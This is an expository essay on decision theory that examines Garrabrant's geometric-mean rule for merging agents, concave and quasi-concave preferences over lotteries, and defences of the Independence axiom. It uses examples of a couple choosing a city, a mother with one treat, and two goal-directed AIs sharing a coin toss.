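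The rule's result also depends on how finely one divides the person. Suppose she has ten equally weighted desires and can pursue only one. To maximize the geometric mean, she would choose at random, with a 10% chance of each, even if one pursuit was nearly certain to succeed and the others were very likely to fail. Garrabrant acknowledges that an agent with too many parts may never really maximize anything. He would add up utilities within some groups of desires, where fairness isn't needed, and use the geometric mean only between groups.

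His case is weaker for one person than for two. Alice can refuse to move, and her life goes worse if Bob always gets his way. Neither is true of a taste for video games, so it is not obvious that a person owes that taste a fair share of her time. People may still balance their desires this way, and someone who does so deliberately is not obviously making a mistake.

Garrabrant connected concavity directly with merging in a brief comment on *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, a forum post about value functions that are concave over lotteries. He understood other researchers to be using these functions to represent the worst case over a set of possible utility functions, whereas for him concavity represented a "capacity for compromise". In his view, an agent that gets at least half the good from a half chance of what it wants can merge or compromise with others by methods such as Nash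 bargaining. He was describing what makes an agent able to merge, and did not claim that every merger must produce an agent with concave preferences.

### Would side payments be better?

One commenter thought Alice and Bob could do better with insurance. If the job falls through, they could move to Boston and Bob could compensate Alice, which would leave both better off than the plan to move to Atlanta.

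Whether this works depends on how much utility Alice gains for each unit Bob gives up. Suppose she gains two. Starting from the plan with Boston as the fallback, he gives up 0.04 in expectation and she gains 0.08. Alice then expects 0.38 and Bob 0.86, and both prefer this to the 0.36 and 0.84 they would get with Atlanta. If she gains only one unit for each unit he gives up, he has to give up 0.06 to bring her to 0.36, which leaves him with 0.84, the same result as with Atlanta. At any worse rate, bringing her to 0.36 would leave him with less than 0.84.

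Garrabrant agreed that if the couple can transfer any amount of utility at a given exchange rate, they should maximize the sum of their utilities at that rate and then make a side payment. If Bob can give Alice two units for each of his own, they should count his utility double. Boston then beats Atlanta by 1.3 to 1.0 when California has no chance of happening, and it remains the better fallback however likely California is. So their choice of city satisfies Independence, and they can settle any unfairness with money. But Garrabrant was assuming that efficient compensation was not available, and he made the decision a big one so that compensation would not obviously be possible.

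The forum post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* develops the point with an example about tokens. In the version discussed in its comments, Alice can exchange each of 100 tokens for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they bargain only over the tokens, Nash's solution gives them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. They would do far better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice. When both value money linearly and have enough of it to pay for any change, the frontier is a straight line, and the Nash solution maximizes the total surplus and divides it equally. A commenter doubted that Alice should get half of the billion dollars when the tokens were worth so little to her. The reply was that neither could get any of the money without the other's agreement.

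Compensation works well for many couples, who can trade favours over the size of the house or whose parents they visit. It helps less when a member values only one thing. The staple AI would use money only to make staples. The paperclip AI can offer it only a better chance of reaching its staple target, so the two still have to choose the odds of a coin flip.

### Whether the couple can have preferences

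Garrabrant also stressed that he was describing the couple's preferences, which may differ from those of either spouse. He asked anyone who thought a couple couldn't have preferences to explain why Bob could.

He was told that it depends on the definition. Economists would call the couple's ranking a social choice function, a rule for turning several people's preferences into a collective decision, and such functions do not behave like preferences. A commenter with the username Closed Limelike Curves explained that a group may have good reasons to use an inefficient or irrational rule. Its members might lie under a better rule, or lack the information or computing power to follow it. But the commenter said one should call such a rule a mechanism or an institution, because it lacks basic properties that we expect of human preferences. By Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum preserves those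 properties. Closed Limelike Curves therefore disliked the name "geometric rationality", which might make people think they had found a rival to the standard theory, and preferred established terms such as "Nash bargaining".

These practical excuses don't apply to Alice and Bob. In Garrabrant's story, nobody lies or lacks information or computing power, and the couple choose Atlanta because they think it is fair. Harsanyi's theorem can't show that they are wrong either, because it assumes that the group satisfies Independence. Like the mother with one treat, the couple violate Independence but still respect unanimous preferences. Switching to a plan that is better for one and no worse for the other never lowers the score, and it raises the score whenever both expect more than zero.

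Garrabrant's question about Bob also raises a problem for his own definition. If Bob balances his desires by a geometric mean, he violates Independence too, so he has no single utility function to contribute to the couple's score. Garrabrant has noted that a geometric mean of non-negative functions that are concave over lotteries is also concave over lotteries. The couple could therefore use Bob's concave value function in place of a utility function, and a merged agent could merge again by the same method.

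The order in which agents merge need not matter either. If Alice and Bob merge with equal weights, and the pair then merges with a third person who has a weight of one third, each of the three ends up with a weight of one third, just as if all three had merged at once with equal weights. This holds only if everyone keeps the same zero point. If the pair measures its gains relative to what it could achieve without the third person, as bargainers usually would, the result may differ from that of a three-way bargain.

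## Which axioms produce concave preferences?

Garrabrant's geometric mean is a formula that determines an agent's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead started with conditions on preferences and proved that any agent who meets them ranks lotteries by expected utility. In the forum post *Concave Utility Question*, Garrabrant asked whether weaker conditions could replace Independence and yield a similar theorem for value functions that are concave over lotteries. Such a theorem would let critics of Independence state what they require of a rational agent in its place.

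### Five axioms and five conclusions

Garrabrant considered lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. He kept completeness (A1), transitivity (A2) and continuity (A3) from the standard theorem. A3 makes any lottery ranked between two others exactly as good as some mixture of them. In place of Independence he put two weaker axioms, where A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B:

- **A4.** If A ≽ B, then pA + (1 − p)B ≽ B for every p.
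- **A5.** If B ≽ pA + (1 − p)B for some p above zero, then B ≽ A.

A4 means that if A is at least as good as B, a mixture of the two is also at least as good as B. A5 means that if a mixture of A and B is no better than B, then A is no better than B either. Independence implies both.

A4 is quasi-concavity stated as a condition on the ranking. On its own, it allows a ranking that is flat at first and then rises. One reader described an agent that is indifferent between all chances of X up to one half and prefers higher chances above that. No concave function can represent this ranking, because the value at one half would have to be at least the average of the values at 0 and 1, but it equals the value at 0, which is lower than the value at 1. A5 rules this agent out because it gains nothing in going from 0 to one half but does gain in going from 0 to 1.

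Garrabrant arranged the possible conclusions in a ladder, where each rung adds a property to the function that represents the ranking.

| The ranking has a representation that is | What is enough to guarantee it |
|---|---|
| C1: any function at all | A1 to A4 |
| C2: quasi-concave | A1 to A4 |
| C3: also continuous | Not A1 to A5 |
| C4: also concave | Not A1 to A5 |
| C5: also linear | A1 to A3 and Independence |

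Even the weakest result needs A4. With two outcomes, one can group together lotteries whose probabilities of the first outcome differ by a rational number, then rank the groups in an order too long for the real numbers to represent. Every interval contains a lottery from every group, so A3 holds, but no numerical value function exists.

### Jumps in value

Alex Mennen found the first counterexample, in which all lotteries are equally good except one sure outcome, which is worse. The mother with one treat might have such preferences if she cared only that Ben get some chance, however small. Her value function jumps as soon as Ben's chance rises above zero. A3 does not prevent this because there are only two levels of value, so there is no lottery of intermediate value that a mixture would have to match.

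Mennen's ranking does have a concave representation, since a concave function may drop suddenly at the edge of its domain. Garrabrant therefore stopped requiring continuity and asked whether the axioms at least guarantee a concave function. He also considered a further axiom, B2, which says that if two lotteries are not equally good, some third lottery ranks strictly between them. This axiom excludes Mennen's example.

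B2 also makes A4 redundant. Suppose A ≽ B, but some mixture C of the two is worse than B. By B2 and A3, some lottery D on the segment between B and C is worse than B and better than C. Then C is a mixture of A and D, and D is better than C, so by A5 D is at least as good as A. This contradicts A ≽ B, because B is better than D. A4 does not follow without B2, since an agent that ranks the exact fair toss between two options below everything else, and is indifferent among the rest, satisfies A1, A2, A3 and A5 but not A4.

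### Eisenstat's theorem

Sam Eisenstat proved that A1 to A4 give a quasi-concave function when there are finitely many outcomes. He measures each lottery against mixtures of the worst and best lotteries, much as the traveller's utility for Bangkok was measured by the chance of Cardiff that she found equally good.

By A4, a mixture is never worse than all of its parts. Every lottery is a mixture of sure outcomes, so one of the sure outcomes is a worst lottery. A best lottery is harder to find because it may be a mixture. Eisenstat takes better and better lotteries that converge to a limit, and he must show that value does not suddenly drop there. A3 constrains value only along straight lines, so he uses A4 to construct a line of good lotteries leading to the limit.

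Value never falls along the line from the worst lottery to the best. If it did, some lottery on the line would be worse than both an earlier one and the best one. That lottery is a mixture of those two, so this would violate A4. By A3, every lottery is as good as some point on the line, and we define the lottery's score as how far along the line that point lies. If a whole stretch of the line is as good as the lottery, we use the midpoint of that stretch. The scores reproduce the ranking, and A4 makes them quasi-concave.

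For the mother who favours neither child, the worst lottery is a certain treat for Abbie and the best is the fair toss. A quarter chance for Ben is halfway between them, so it scores ½, as does a three-quarter chance. As Ben's chance increases, the scores rise in a straight line to the fair toss and then fall in a straight line. They are therefore concave, even if we started from the bell-shaped curve, which was not. Scoring lotteries this way does not give a concave function for every ranking.

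### An ordering that no concave function fits

Garrabrant's own counterexample needs only two outcomes. Let x be the chance that Ben gets the treat, and suppose the mother ranks these chances by

u(x) = ½ − (x − ⅓)³(x − ⅔).

The score rises until x = 7/12 and then falls. Any continuous ranking with this shape satisfies A1 to A5 and B2. But the score is not concave, because its slope drops to zero at x = ⅓ and then becomes positive again.

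Relabelling the scores keeps the ranking but does not make the curve concave. The curve is level at x = ⅓, where the score is ½, so the new scale would have to stretch the scores near ½ enormously to remove the level spot. Taking the cube root of u − ½ does this. But the score is also ½ at x = ⅔, where the original curve falls with a finite, nonzero slope. The same stretching makes the new curve vertical there, which is impossible for a concave curve between its endpoints.

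No other relabelling works either. Suppose v is concave and gives the same ranking, and let R be the rise in v from ⅓ to the peak, a distance of ¼. A concave curve rises fastest at the start, so v rises by at least 4tR between ⅓ and ⅓ + t. The lottery at ⅓ + t is exactly as good as the one at ⅔ − s, where s is roughly 9t³. So v falls by at least 4tR between ⅔ − s and ⅔, and because it is concave, it must keep falling at least as fast until x = 1. As t shrinks, that rate grows without limit, so v(1) cannot be finite.

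| Step t from ⅓ | Matching step s from ⅔ | Smallest possible fall in v from ⅔ to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 20R |
| 0.01 | 0.0000087 | 1,500R |
| 0.001 | 0.000000009 | 150,000R |

The required fall grows without limit, so no such v exists.

A ranking determines which lotteries are equally good, and relabelling must treat those alike, though it can alter how fast value changes at any one lottery. If value changes infinitely faster at ⅔ than at ⅓ on one smooth scale, no scale can give both points slopes that fit a concave curve. A4 and A5 restrict only the direction of preference, so they cannot limit the ratio between the slopes. Garrabrant concluded that concavity needs structure that is hard to express in terms of preferences, and he doubted that any simple axioms would supply it.

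### What mathematicians already knew

The statistician Bruno de Finetti in the 1940s and the mathematician Werner Fenchel in 1953 had already investigated which quasi-concave functions can be made concave by relabelling. *Concavifying the Quasiconcave*, by Connell and Rasmusen, gives an exact test. For a continuous curve that rises and then falls, the test matches each point left of the peak with the equally good point on the right. A strictly concave relabelling exists if the curve never levels out for a stretch, if away from the peak the matching never stretches or shrinks distances without limit, and if the rate of stretching does not fluctuate too wildly. Garrabrant's curve fails the second condition.

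Economists met the same problem with preferences over bundles of goods. Yakar Kannai's *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions* (1977) characterized the preferences that have a concave utility function. Hosoya (2021) writes that economists are nevertheless reluctant to assume concavity, mainly because it is difficult to interpret in economic terms. Concavity limits how matching distances can stretch, which is harder to understand as an attitude than preferring a mixture to the worse of its parts.

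Two later results by Kannai show that the difference may matter little. *Remarks concerning concave utility functions on finite sets* (Kannai 2005) constructs concave utility functions for convex preferences over finitely many options. Likewise, each row of the table in Garrabrant's example requires only a large but finite fall, and the contradiction comes from taking ever smaller steps. So nobody could show from a finite number of the mother's choices that her preferences lack a concave utility function. *Non-standard concave utility functions* (Kannai 1992) found that every reasonable concave preference ordering has a concave utility function if utilities can come from a larger number system than the reals.

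### Betweenness

The economist Chew Soo Hong introduced betweenness, the best-known weakening of Independence in this area. Under betweenness, if A is better than B, every mixture that gives both a positive probability must be worse than A and better than B. If A and B are equally good, every mixture must be as good as they are. Betweenness therefore excludes a preference for randomizing, so a mother who prefers the coin toss violates it.

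An agent can satisfy betweenness and still violate Independence. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, proved that such an agent ranks lotteries by something close to expected utility, except that the utility of an outcome may depend on the value v of the whole lottery. For instance, suppose a traveller gives Amsterdam utility 0, Cardiff 1 and Bangkok (1 + v)/3. If a lottery has chance b of Bangkok and c of Cardiff, its value solves

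v = b(1 + v)/3 + c, so v = (c + b/3)/(1 − b/3).

Bangkok for certain has value ½. So does a lottery with equal chances of Cardiff and Amsterdam, and so does every mixture of these two options. But if the traveller mixes each option half and half with Amsterdam, the mixture with Bangkok is worth 0.20 and the mixture with Cardiff is worth 0.25. Independence would require the two mixtures to have equal value.

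This traveller also satisfies A1 to A5, but her preferences have no concave representation. On a plot of b and c, the lotteries with value ½ form a straight line. Along it, a small extra chance of Cardiff in place of Amsterdam raises v at a rate of 1.43 when b is 0.9 and 1.03 when b is 0.1. Relabelling multiplies both rates by the same factor, so they stay unequal. A concave function would need equal rates, because a plane that touches its graph from above at one interior point of a straight indifference line touches it all along the line. Fenchel gave an early example of this kind, which Connell and Rasmusen discuss.

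A value function that is concave over lotteries can therefore satisfy betweenness only if its indifference lines are parallel, which makes the agent an expected utility maximizer. Garrabrant's axioms allow agents who never prefer a coin toss to the better of its two outcomes and who violate Independence for reasons unrelated to compromise.

Dekel notes that betweenness is the weakest condition that makes preferences both quasi-concave and quasi-convex (a mixture is never better than the better of its parts). The usual proof that games have a Nash equilibrium requires quasi-concavity, and quasi-convexity matters for an agent's consistency over time. A merged agent that strictly prefers a coin toss between two options to either option violates quasi-convexity.

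### Quadratic welfare functions

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, made the preference for randomizing an axiom. They wanted a version of Harsanyi's theorem for a society that cares whether its procedures are fair. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the members are expected utility maximizers. The group respects their unanimous preferences and satisfies a stronger form of continuity than A3, which rules out Mennen's jump. Two axioms take the place of Independence for the group:

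- **Mixture symmetry.** If the group finds A and B equally good, it finds pA + (1 − p)B and (1 − p)A + pB equally good.
- **Randomization preference.** If the group finds A and B equally good, but one member prefers A and another prefers B, the group prefers a fair toss between them to either.

Epstein and Segal proved that a group meets these conditions exactly when it ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities that is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave. A quadratic function traces a parabola along the line between two lotteries. If the group ranks the two lotteries equally, the parabola is symmetric about the midpoint, as mixture symmetry requires.

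For two members with positive expected utilities x and y, one family of such functions is

W = λ(x² + y²) + 2xy, where λ is at least 0 and less than 1.

At λ = 0 the group ranks lotteries by the product of the utilities, as Garrabrant's geometric mean does with equal weights. As λ approaches 1, W approaches (x + y)², which gives the same ranking as Harsanyi's sum. For every function in the family, √W gives the same ranking as W and is concave. This is because multiplying both utilities by any positive number multiplies √W by the same number, and a positive quasi-concave function with that property is concave.

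Mixture symmetry also excludes Garrabrant's counterexample. The mother in that example is indifferent between giving Ben a ⅓ chance and a ⅔ chance, so mixture symmetry would require the best chance to be ½, but it is 7/12. An axiom about the ranking alone can therefore achieve part of what Garrabrant thought would be hard. But he wanted axioms that every continuous concave function satisfies, and mixture symmetry is too strong for that. Even the geometric mean violates it when there are three members. Suppose the members have equal weights, A gives them expected utilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and B gives each of them 0.2. The geometric mean is indifferent between A and B because the products of the utilities are equal. But a quarter chance of A and a three-quarter chance of B has a product of about 0.0107, while the reverse odds give about 0.0102.

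Epstein and Segal defend the axiom by arguing that if the group finds A and B equally good, the claims of the members who prefer A balance those of the members who prefer B. Preferring odds that favour one side would then show bias. With three members, though, the group may prefer uneven odds because they avoid concentrating utility on one person. Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991) proposed the same axiom for individuals in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*. They noted that it is weaker than betweenness, so it can accommodate people who like randomizing as well as people who don't.

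### People who randomize on purpose

In experiments, people who face the same choice several times often choose differently. Most theories attribute this to changing tastes or to mistakes. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) develops Machina's idea that people may vary their choices on purpose because they prefer a mixture of the options. The agent in this model picks the best lottery it can create by randomizing over a menu. One example is an agent who maximizes the product of two expected utilities.

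Models of changing tastes usually imply Regularity, the condition that removing an option from a menu never makes the remaining options less likely to be chosen. The theory predicts that a deliberate randomizer can violate Regularity, because options may be useful only together. Suppose the mother can give the treat to Abbie, give it to Ben, or give each child a biscuit worth 0.4 to them, and she maximizes the lower of the children's expected utilities. She tosses a coin for the treat, so Abbie gets it half the time. If giving it to Ben is no longer an option, she always gives out biscuits, and Abbie's chance of the treat drops to zero.

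Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite several experiments as evidence that people randomize deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva asked people the same question three times in a row and told them it would be repeated. Many still varied their answers, and most participants later said they had done so deliberately. Kircher and colleagues offered people a choice between €7.50 for themselves and nothing for someone else, €5 for each, or a lottery between the two, and about a third chose to randomize. Dwenger and colleagues studied applicants to German universities who had to submit several rankings, only one of which, chosen at random, would count. A significant fraction submitted inconsistent rankings even when they had no strategic reason to.

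These findings are good evidence that some people prefer to randomize, but weaker evidence that the preference is rational, since people also randomize to avoid regret or responsibility. Only the experiment with the €5 split involves a conflict between two people's interests, and in that experiment the chooser had a stake in the result.

### Does a merger need concavity?

A successor that prefers a coin toss between paperclips and staples only has to rank the toss above getting either one for certain. Quasi-concavity allows this ranking, and strict quasi-concavity requires it whenever the two goals are equally good. Epstein and Segal likewise write that any strictly quasi-concave welfare function can express a concern for fair chances. A successor with the bell as its value function would behave exactly like one with the dome.

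Concavity becomes useful when merged agents merge again and combine their value functions. Suppose one agent prefers a low chance of paperclips and another a high chance. The first scores chances of 0, ½ and 1 at 1, 0.1 and 0.05, and the second scores them at 0.05, 0.1 and 1. Both score functions are quasi-concave, but their geometric mean is 0.22 at the ends and 0.10 in the middle, so the new agent would rate a fair coin toss between the two goals below certainty of either one. With the concave scores 1, ½ and 0 for the first agent and 0, ½ and 1 for the second, the geometric mean would be 0 at the ends and ½ in the middle.

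Agents whose rankings have a concave representation can avoid this trap by agreeing to use one. An agent like the mother in Garrabrant's counterexample has no concave representation. Agents who do have one must still choose which to use, because different concave representations lead to different compromises. A natural candidate is the least concave representation, which the economist Gérard Debreu studied. Every other concave representation is a concave transformation of it. For an expected utility maximizer, the least concave representation is ordinary expected utility.

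A successor formed by merging expected utility maximizers rarely faces this problem. Each member's expected utility is linear in probabilities, so combining these utilities with any concave, increasing rule, such as taking their geometric mean or minimum, gives a function that is concave over lotteries. If the successor records its original members' utilities, a later merger can start again from those. The missing theorem matters more to someone who wants to derive concavity from rationality alone, without assuming that the agent is a compromise between others.

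## Can fairness be written into the outcomes instead?

Defenders of Independence can answer the example of the mother with one treat by counting "Abbie gets it after a fair toss" and "Abbie simply gets it" as different outcomes. An ordinary utility function can then represent the mother's preferences. If the same answer works for Garrabrant's couple and for a successor to the paperclip and staple AIs, merging gives no reason to drop Independence.

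### Diamond, Machina and Harsanyi

The dispute began when the economist Peter Diamond (1967) commented on Harsanyi's derivation of the weighted sum in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. He compared two plans for two people when only one can benefit.

| Plan | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | First person benefits | Second person benefits |
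| Unfair | First person benefits | First person benefits |

Suppose it is equally good whichever person benefits. Then the two plans have equally good results however the coin lands, so anyone who judges plans only by their results must find them equally good. Diamond thought the first plan was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake". He was willing to say that an individual should care only about final results, but he thought a society may also care how it makes its choices. He therefore rejected Harsanyi's requirement that the group satisfy Independence, but accepted Independence for each member.

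Machina's parent example raises the problem within a single person's preferences. In the full story, which Machina published in 1989, the mother tosses the coin and one child loses. The loser points out that the mother prefers a toss to simply giving the treat to the other child, and asks her to toss again. The mother refuses because the loser has already had a chance. She evidently doesn't treat "Abbie gets the treat after a toss" as the same outcome as "Abbie gets the treat". Machina took this to mean that a chance can go on mattering after someone has lost it, though a defender of Independence can take it to mean that there were more than two outcomes all along.

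Harsanyi answered Diamond in 1975. He argued that people who choose on behalf of others should meet at least the standard of rationality they apply to their private affairs, so the axioms apply to social choices too. He also doubted that the coin toss makes anything fairer. Even if chances did matter, he argued, the lottery of birth has already given each person an equal chance of being in either position.

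The point about birth fits badly with a defence of Independence because it lets a past chance count towards what is fair now, as the mother does when she refuses a second toss. It also doesn't help the staple AI, which has no reason to care that it might have been built to want paperclips.

### Broome's principle

The philosopher John Broome gave the defence its best-known form. Under his principle, which Baccelli and Mongin (2021) quote in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, we should treat two outcomes as different exactly when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

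Under the principle, the mother's case is not a counterexample to Independence. If it is rational to prefer that Abbie win the treat in a fair toss rather than by favouritism, these are different outcomes and the mother's preferences don't violate the axiom. If it isn't rational, the outcomes are the same, and her preferences violate the axiom but are irrational.

The redescription can even make the mother a utilitarian. Suppose each child has utility 1 for getting the treat, 0 for losing a fair toss and −0.2 for going without because the mother chose the other child without a toss. A toss then gives a total of 1 however it lands, while choosing a child outright gives 0.8. Harsanyi's sum is now higher with the toss, because unfair treatment counts as a harm to the child.

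The two AIs don't fit this picture as easily. The staple AI cares only about reaching its target. Losing to paperclips is just as bad for it after a fair toss as without one, and the paperclip AI likes its paperclips equally either way. So neither AI has a reason to distinguish "paperclips after a toss" from "paperclips". Each insists on the toss only for the chance it offers before the coin lands.

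A defender could reply that the successor has a reason of its own, which is to honour the agreement that created it. "Paperclips, as agreed" would then be better than "paperclips, in breach of the agreement". But any machine that follows its instructions maximizes the utility of following them. On this reply, a successor would count as an expected utility maximizer however strange its preferences were, as long as its makers had agreed to them.

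### Making the couple's utility depend on the job offer

Under Garrabrant's post, a commenter applied the redescription to Alice and Bob, who choose Atlanta over Boston as a fallback only because Bob has a good chance of a job in California. The commenter proposed making their joint utility function depend on whether Bob gets the job offer. It could follow his wishes if he does and Alice's if he doesn't. The commenter found it strange for an agent's preferences to change with its own beliefs, and far more natural for an agent to care about events in the world, perhaps in different ways depending on what has happened.

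Such a function gives the right answer in Garrabrant's story. It has trouble when the odds change. Let u(A) and u(B) be the couple's utilities for Atlanta and Boston after a failed offer, and q the chance that the offer comes. The two plans have the same result if it does come, so the plan with Atlanta as the fallback beats the plan with Boston by

(1 − q)[u(A) − u(B)].

A larger q shrinks the difference but cannot change its sign. A couple with this utility function must therefore choose the same fallback at every chance below 100%, but Garrabrant's couple don't. The table shows the scores for their plans, calculated as before with the same illustrative utilities.

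| Chance of the offer | Score with Atlanta as fallback | Score with Boston as fallback | Fallback chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.140 | 0.158 | Boston |
| 10% | 0.160 | 0.165 | Boston |
| 20% | 0.194 | 0.180 | Atlanta |
| 80% | 0.302 | 0.270 | Atlanta |

The couple's choice flips when the chance of Bob getting the job passes one in eight. If one couple had a 10% chance and another had a 20% chance, and both have just heard that Bob didn't get the job, then the same thing has happened to both and they have the same two cities left. For their utility functions to explain why one couple chooses Boston and the other Atlanta, the outcome has to include the chance they had as well as the failed offer, so it must be something like "Atlanta, after an offer that had a 20% chance of coming".

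Coins raise the same difficulty. If California is unavailable, the couple would most like a one-third chance of Atlanta. A utility function that favours Atlanta if a certain coin lands heads and Boston if it lands tails achieves this if the coin lands heads a third of the time. If the coin lands heads three quarters of the time, the couple following that function go to Atlanta with probability 0.75, which scores 0.144. They would rather go to Boston on heads and Atlanta on tails, which scores 0.159.

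The commenter's proposal works for carrying out a plan. A couple who know the chance is 80% can settle on Atlanta, adopt a utility function that favours Atlanta after a failed offer, and follow it from then on. But they have to know the odds before they can write the function, and they use the geometric mean to decide what to write. Dai made a similar complaint about the AIs' coin toss, where an expected utility maximizer also takes over only after the choice has been made some other way.

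The commenter may instead mean that the couple ought to have preferences that don't depend on the odds. That would be a reason to think the couple are wrong, but it would not show that their preferences satisfy Independence.

### Fallenstein and the kindergarten teacher

In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Benja Fallenstein (2012) defends Independence by first defining an outcome as all the information about the world, past, present and future, that matters to the agent's ultimate values, and nothing else. She then compares the axiom with a rule about evidence: if one result of an experiment would make a plan look better and the other would make it look no worse, the plan should already look better.

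By her rule, Alice and Bob should prefer the plan with Boston even before they know whether the offer will come. They would not care which fallback they had picked if they learned that it had come, and they would prefer Boston if they learned that it had not and compared the two cities afresh. Garrabrant rejects the fresh comparison. He thinks the couple should still take into account that they might have gone to California, and should be content with Atlanta.

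Fallenstein discusses a version of Machina's example in which a parent has one old car to give to one of two children. She asks whether, instead of flipping a coin, the parent would be just as happy to ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better, assuming the parent thinks either answer equally likely. Most people would say no. But both methods give each child a 50% chance, so a parent who prefers the coin cares about more than each child's probability of getting the car. That parent should already have objected to an assumption the theory makes before it introduces Independence, that only the probabilities of outcomes matter.

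Fallenstein concludes that if the parent cares about the method of choosing, it belongs in the outcome. "I tossed a coin and my younger child got the car" can be better than "I asked the teacher and my younger child got the car". She denies that a child's having had a 50% chance is a property of the world that anyone could aim for. The parent's having *assigned* 50% to each child is such a property, but the teacher example shows that the parent probably didn't want that either.

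This is a good objection to Machina's example as a case against Independence. If the mother wants an impartial procedure, then a function that scores lotteries by their probabilities, whether straight or curved, doesn't capture what she cares about. She would reject the teacher, but both the dome and the bell give the teacher and the coin the same score.

The AIs, by contrast, would accept the teacher. If both thought the answer equally likely to favour paperclips or staples, and neither could influence it, each would have the half chance it wanted. Alice and Bob's case is similar, since the uncertainty that changes their choice comes from an employer who isn't trying to be fair. These agents care about the probabilities themselves and are indifferent between methods that give the same odds, so including the method in the outcome would not remove their violation of Independence.

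Fallenstein thinks something has gone badly wrong if such an agent tries to steer the world towards a probability distribution rather than an outcome. That seems right for a lone agent. The members of a merger, however, can agree on a distribution but not on an outcome.

### A taste too weak to pay for

Another defence accepts that the parent prefers the coin but denies that the preference is strong enough to count against Independence. Academian (2010), in *VNM expected utility theory*, suggests reading the axioms as concerning only strong preferences, those for which the agent would give up some probability of something important. If the parent is indifferent between the children in this sense, Independence implies only that she would make no such sacrifice to have a coin toss. She may still toss the coin when that requires no sacrifice.

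She may not prefer a procedure that gives each child a 49% chance of getting the car and leaves a 2% chance that nobody gets it. Academian thinks this is reasonable, because she can pick a child in her head and make it up to the other one later.

That sounds plausible for a family with many treats and favours to come, but the two AIs have only one universe to divide, and their preference for the toss is not weak. Suppose the toss used up resources and cut the chance of success from 0.52 for paperclips and 0.50 for staples to 0.42 for either. Each AI would still expect 0.21 from the toss, against 0.20 from a fight, so both would accept it, while the staple AI would still refuse a successor that always made paperclips. Choosing the toss over that successor would lower the chance that anyone's goal succeeds by ten percentage points.

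Kendiukhov (2026), in *On The Independence Axiom*, makes the general form of this reply, that Academian's reading covers only violations too slight to matter. Against Fallenstein, he grants that Independence is almost trivially true for an ideal reasoner that ranks complete plans in advance, but questions whether real agents should imitate such a reasoner. He concedes more than he needs to, because Alice and Bob violate the axiom even though they rank complete plans in advance, covering what they will do with and without the offer. Fallenstein's argument depends on what she allows an outcome to include, not on the advance planning.

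### The charge of emptiness

If the odds may enter the outcome, it is hard to find any behaviour that Independence forbids. Take any rule V for scoring lotteries, however odd. Relabel each prize x of a lottery L as "x, won in L", and give it the utility V(L). Every prize of L then has the same utility, so

EU(L) = p₁V(L) + p₂V(L) + … + pₙV(L) = V(L),

because the probabilities add up to 1. An agent with the mother's dome maximizes expected utility under this description. So does a mother who thinks that the ideal chance for Ben is exactly 37% and that 36% and 38% are catastrophes.

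Kendiukhov distinguishes an abstract version of Independence from an applied one. In the abstract version, outcomes may include the agent's feelings, how a choice was randomized and the history of the decision. No pattern of choices can violate this version, and he argues that it therefore gives no guidance. The applied version defines outcomes as the things people ordinarily care about, such as money or lives saved. People can and do violate this version, and he argues only against it.

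Baccelli and Mongin trace this worry to the first responses to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate Independence. One response defended the axiom by treating winning nothing and regretting it as a different outcome from simply winning nothing. In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained that zero would then no longer be the same as zero. In 1975 the psychologist Amos Tversky wrote that without constraints on such redescriptions the theory becomes empty, both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it.

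Baccelli and Mongin add a more technical complaint, which they illustrate with two examples from the economist Amartya Sen. In one, a polite guest takes the smaller of two pieces of cake, but takes the middle piece when there is also a larger one. This breaks the rule that an option chosen from a large menu should still be chosen from a smaller menu that contains it. We can restore the rule by describing the pieces as "largest", "next to largest" and so on, or by including in each option what it leaves for the other guest. But in the second description the two menus have no options in common, so the rule no longer applies to them. Baccelli and Mongin would like a defence in which the axiom, applied to the new outcomes, leads to the puzzling choice rather than merely permitting it, as it does here.

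Putting odds into outcomes has the same effect on Independence. If every prize is labeled with the odds at which the agent won it, mixing a lottery A with another lottery changes the labels on A's prizes. The new lottery then doesn't contain the original A, so the axiom doesn't apply.

Writing the coin into the outcomes also undermines the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which assumes that the agent can rank every lottery over the outcomes. One of these lotteries would be a fair toss between "Abbie gets the treat, and there was no toss" and "Ben gets the treat, and there was no toss", which is impossible because in both outcomes there was no toss. Academian admits this problem, which arises because the theorem's proof assumes that the agent doesn't care about the source of the probabilities. He points to a theory that the mathematician Ethan Bolker published in 1967, which avoids that assumption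 but doesn't determine an agent's utilities as precisely.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz distinguishes the expected utility rule from the usual argument for it. The rule can be treated as a general connection between what an agent believes, wants and does, with no restriction on what it may want. The usual argument is that anyone who breaks the rule also breaks the axioms. But this argument depends on the agent having preferences over arbitrary lotteries of outcomes, which is doubtful when an agent may care about anything at all. Someone who keeps the rule without restricting what agents may want needs a different argument for it.

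### How much a limit on redescription saves

Broome's principle is meant to keep Independence from becoming empty. Suppose a traveller prefers Freedonia to Sylvania but reverses that preference when a third trip enters the lottery. Under the principle, she can't defend the reversal by saying that a Freedonia trip won at those odds is a different trip. She would have to give a reason why it is rational to care about the odds. If she has none, her preferences violate Independence. The mother with the 37% ideal fails in the same way.

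Fallenstein, who raised the worry about emptiness, sets limits too. She thinks agents may care about almost anything, but decision theory still constrains them because there are many things they don't care about, such as the exact arrangement of atoms in the sun. She also requires an agent to state its wishes as properties of the world that don't depend on which agent is acting. Suppose two AIs have the same values, but one controls the stock markets and the other the nuclear weapons. If each cared about what it could itself have done, they might come into conflict over what to do next.

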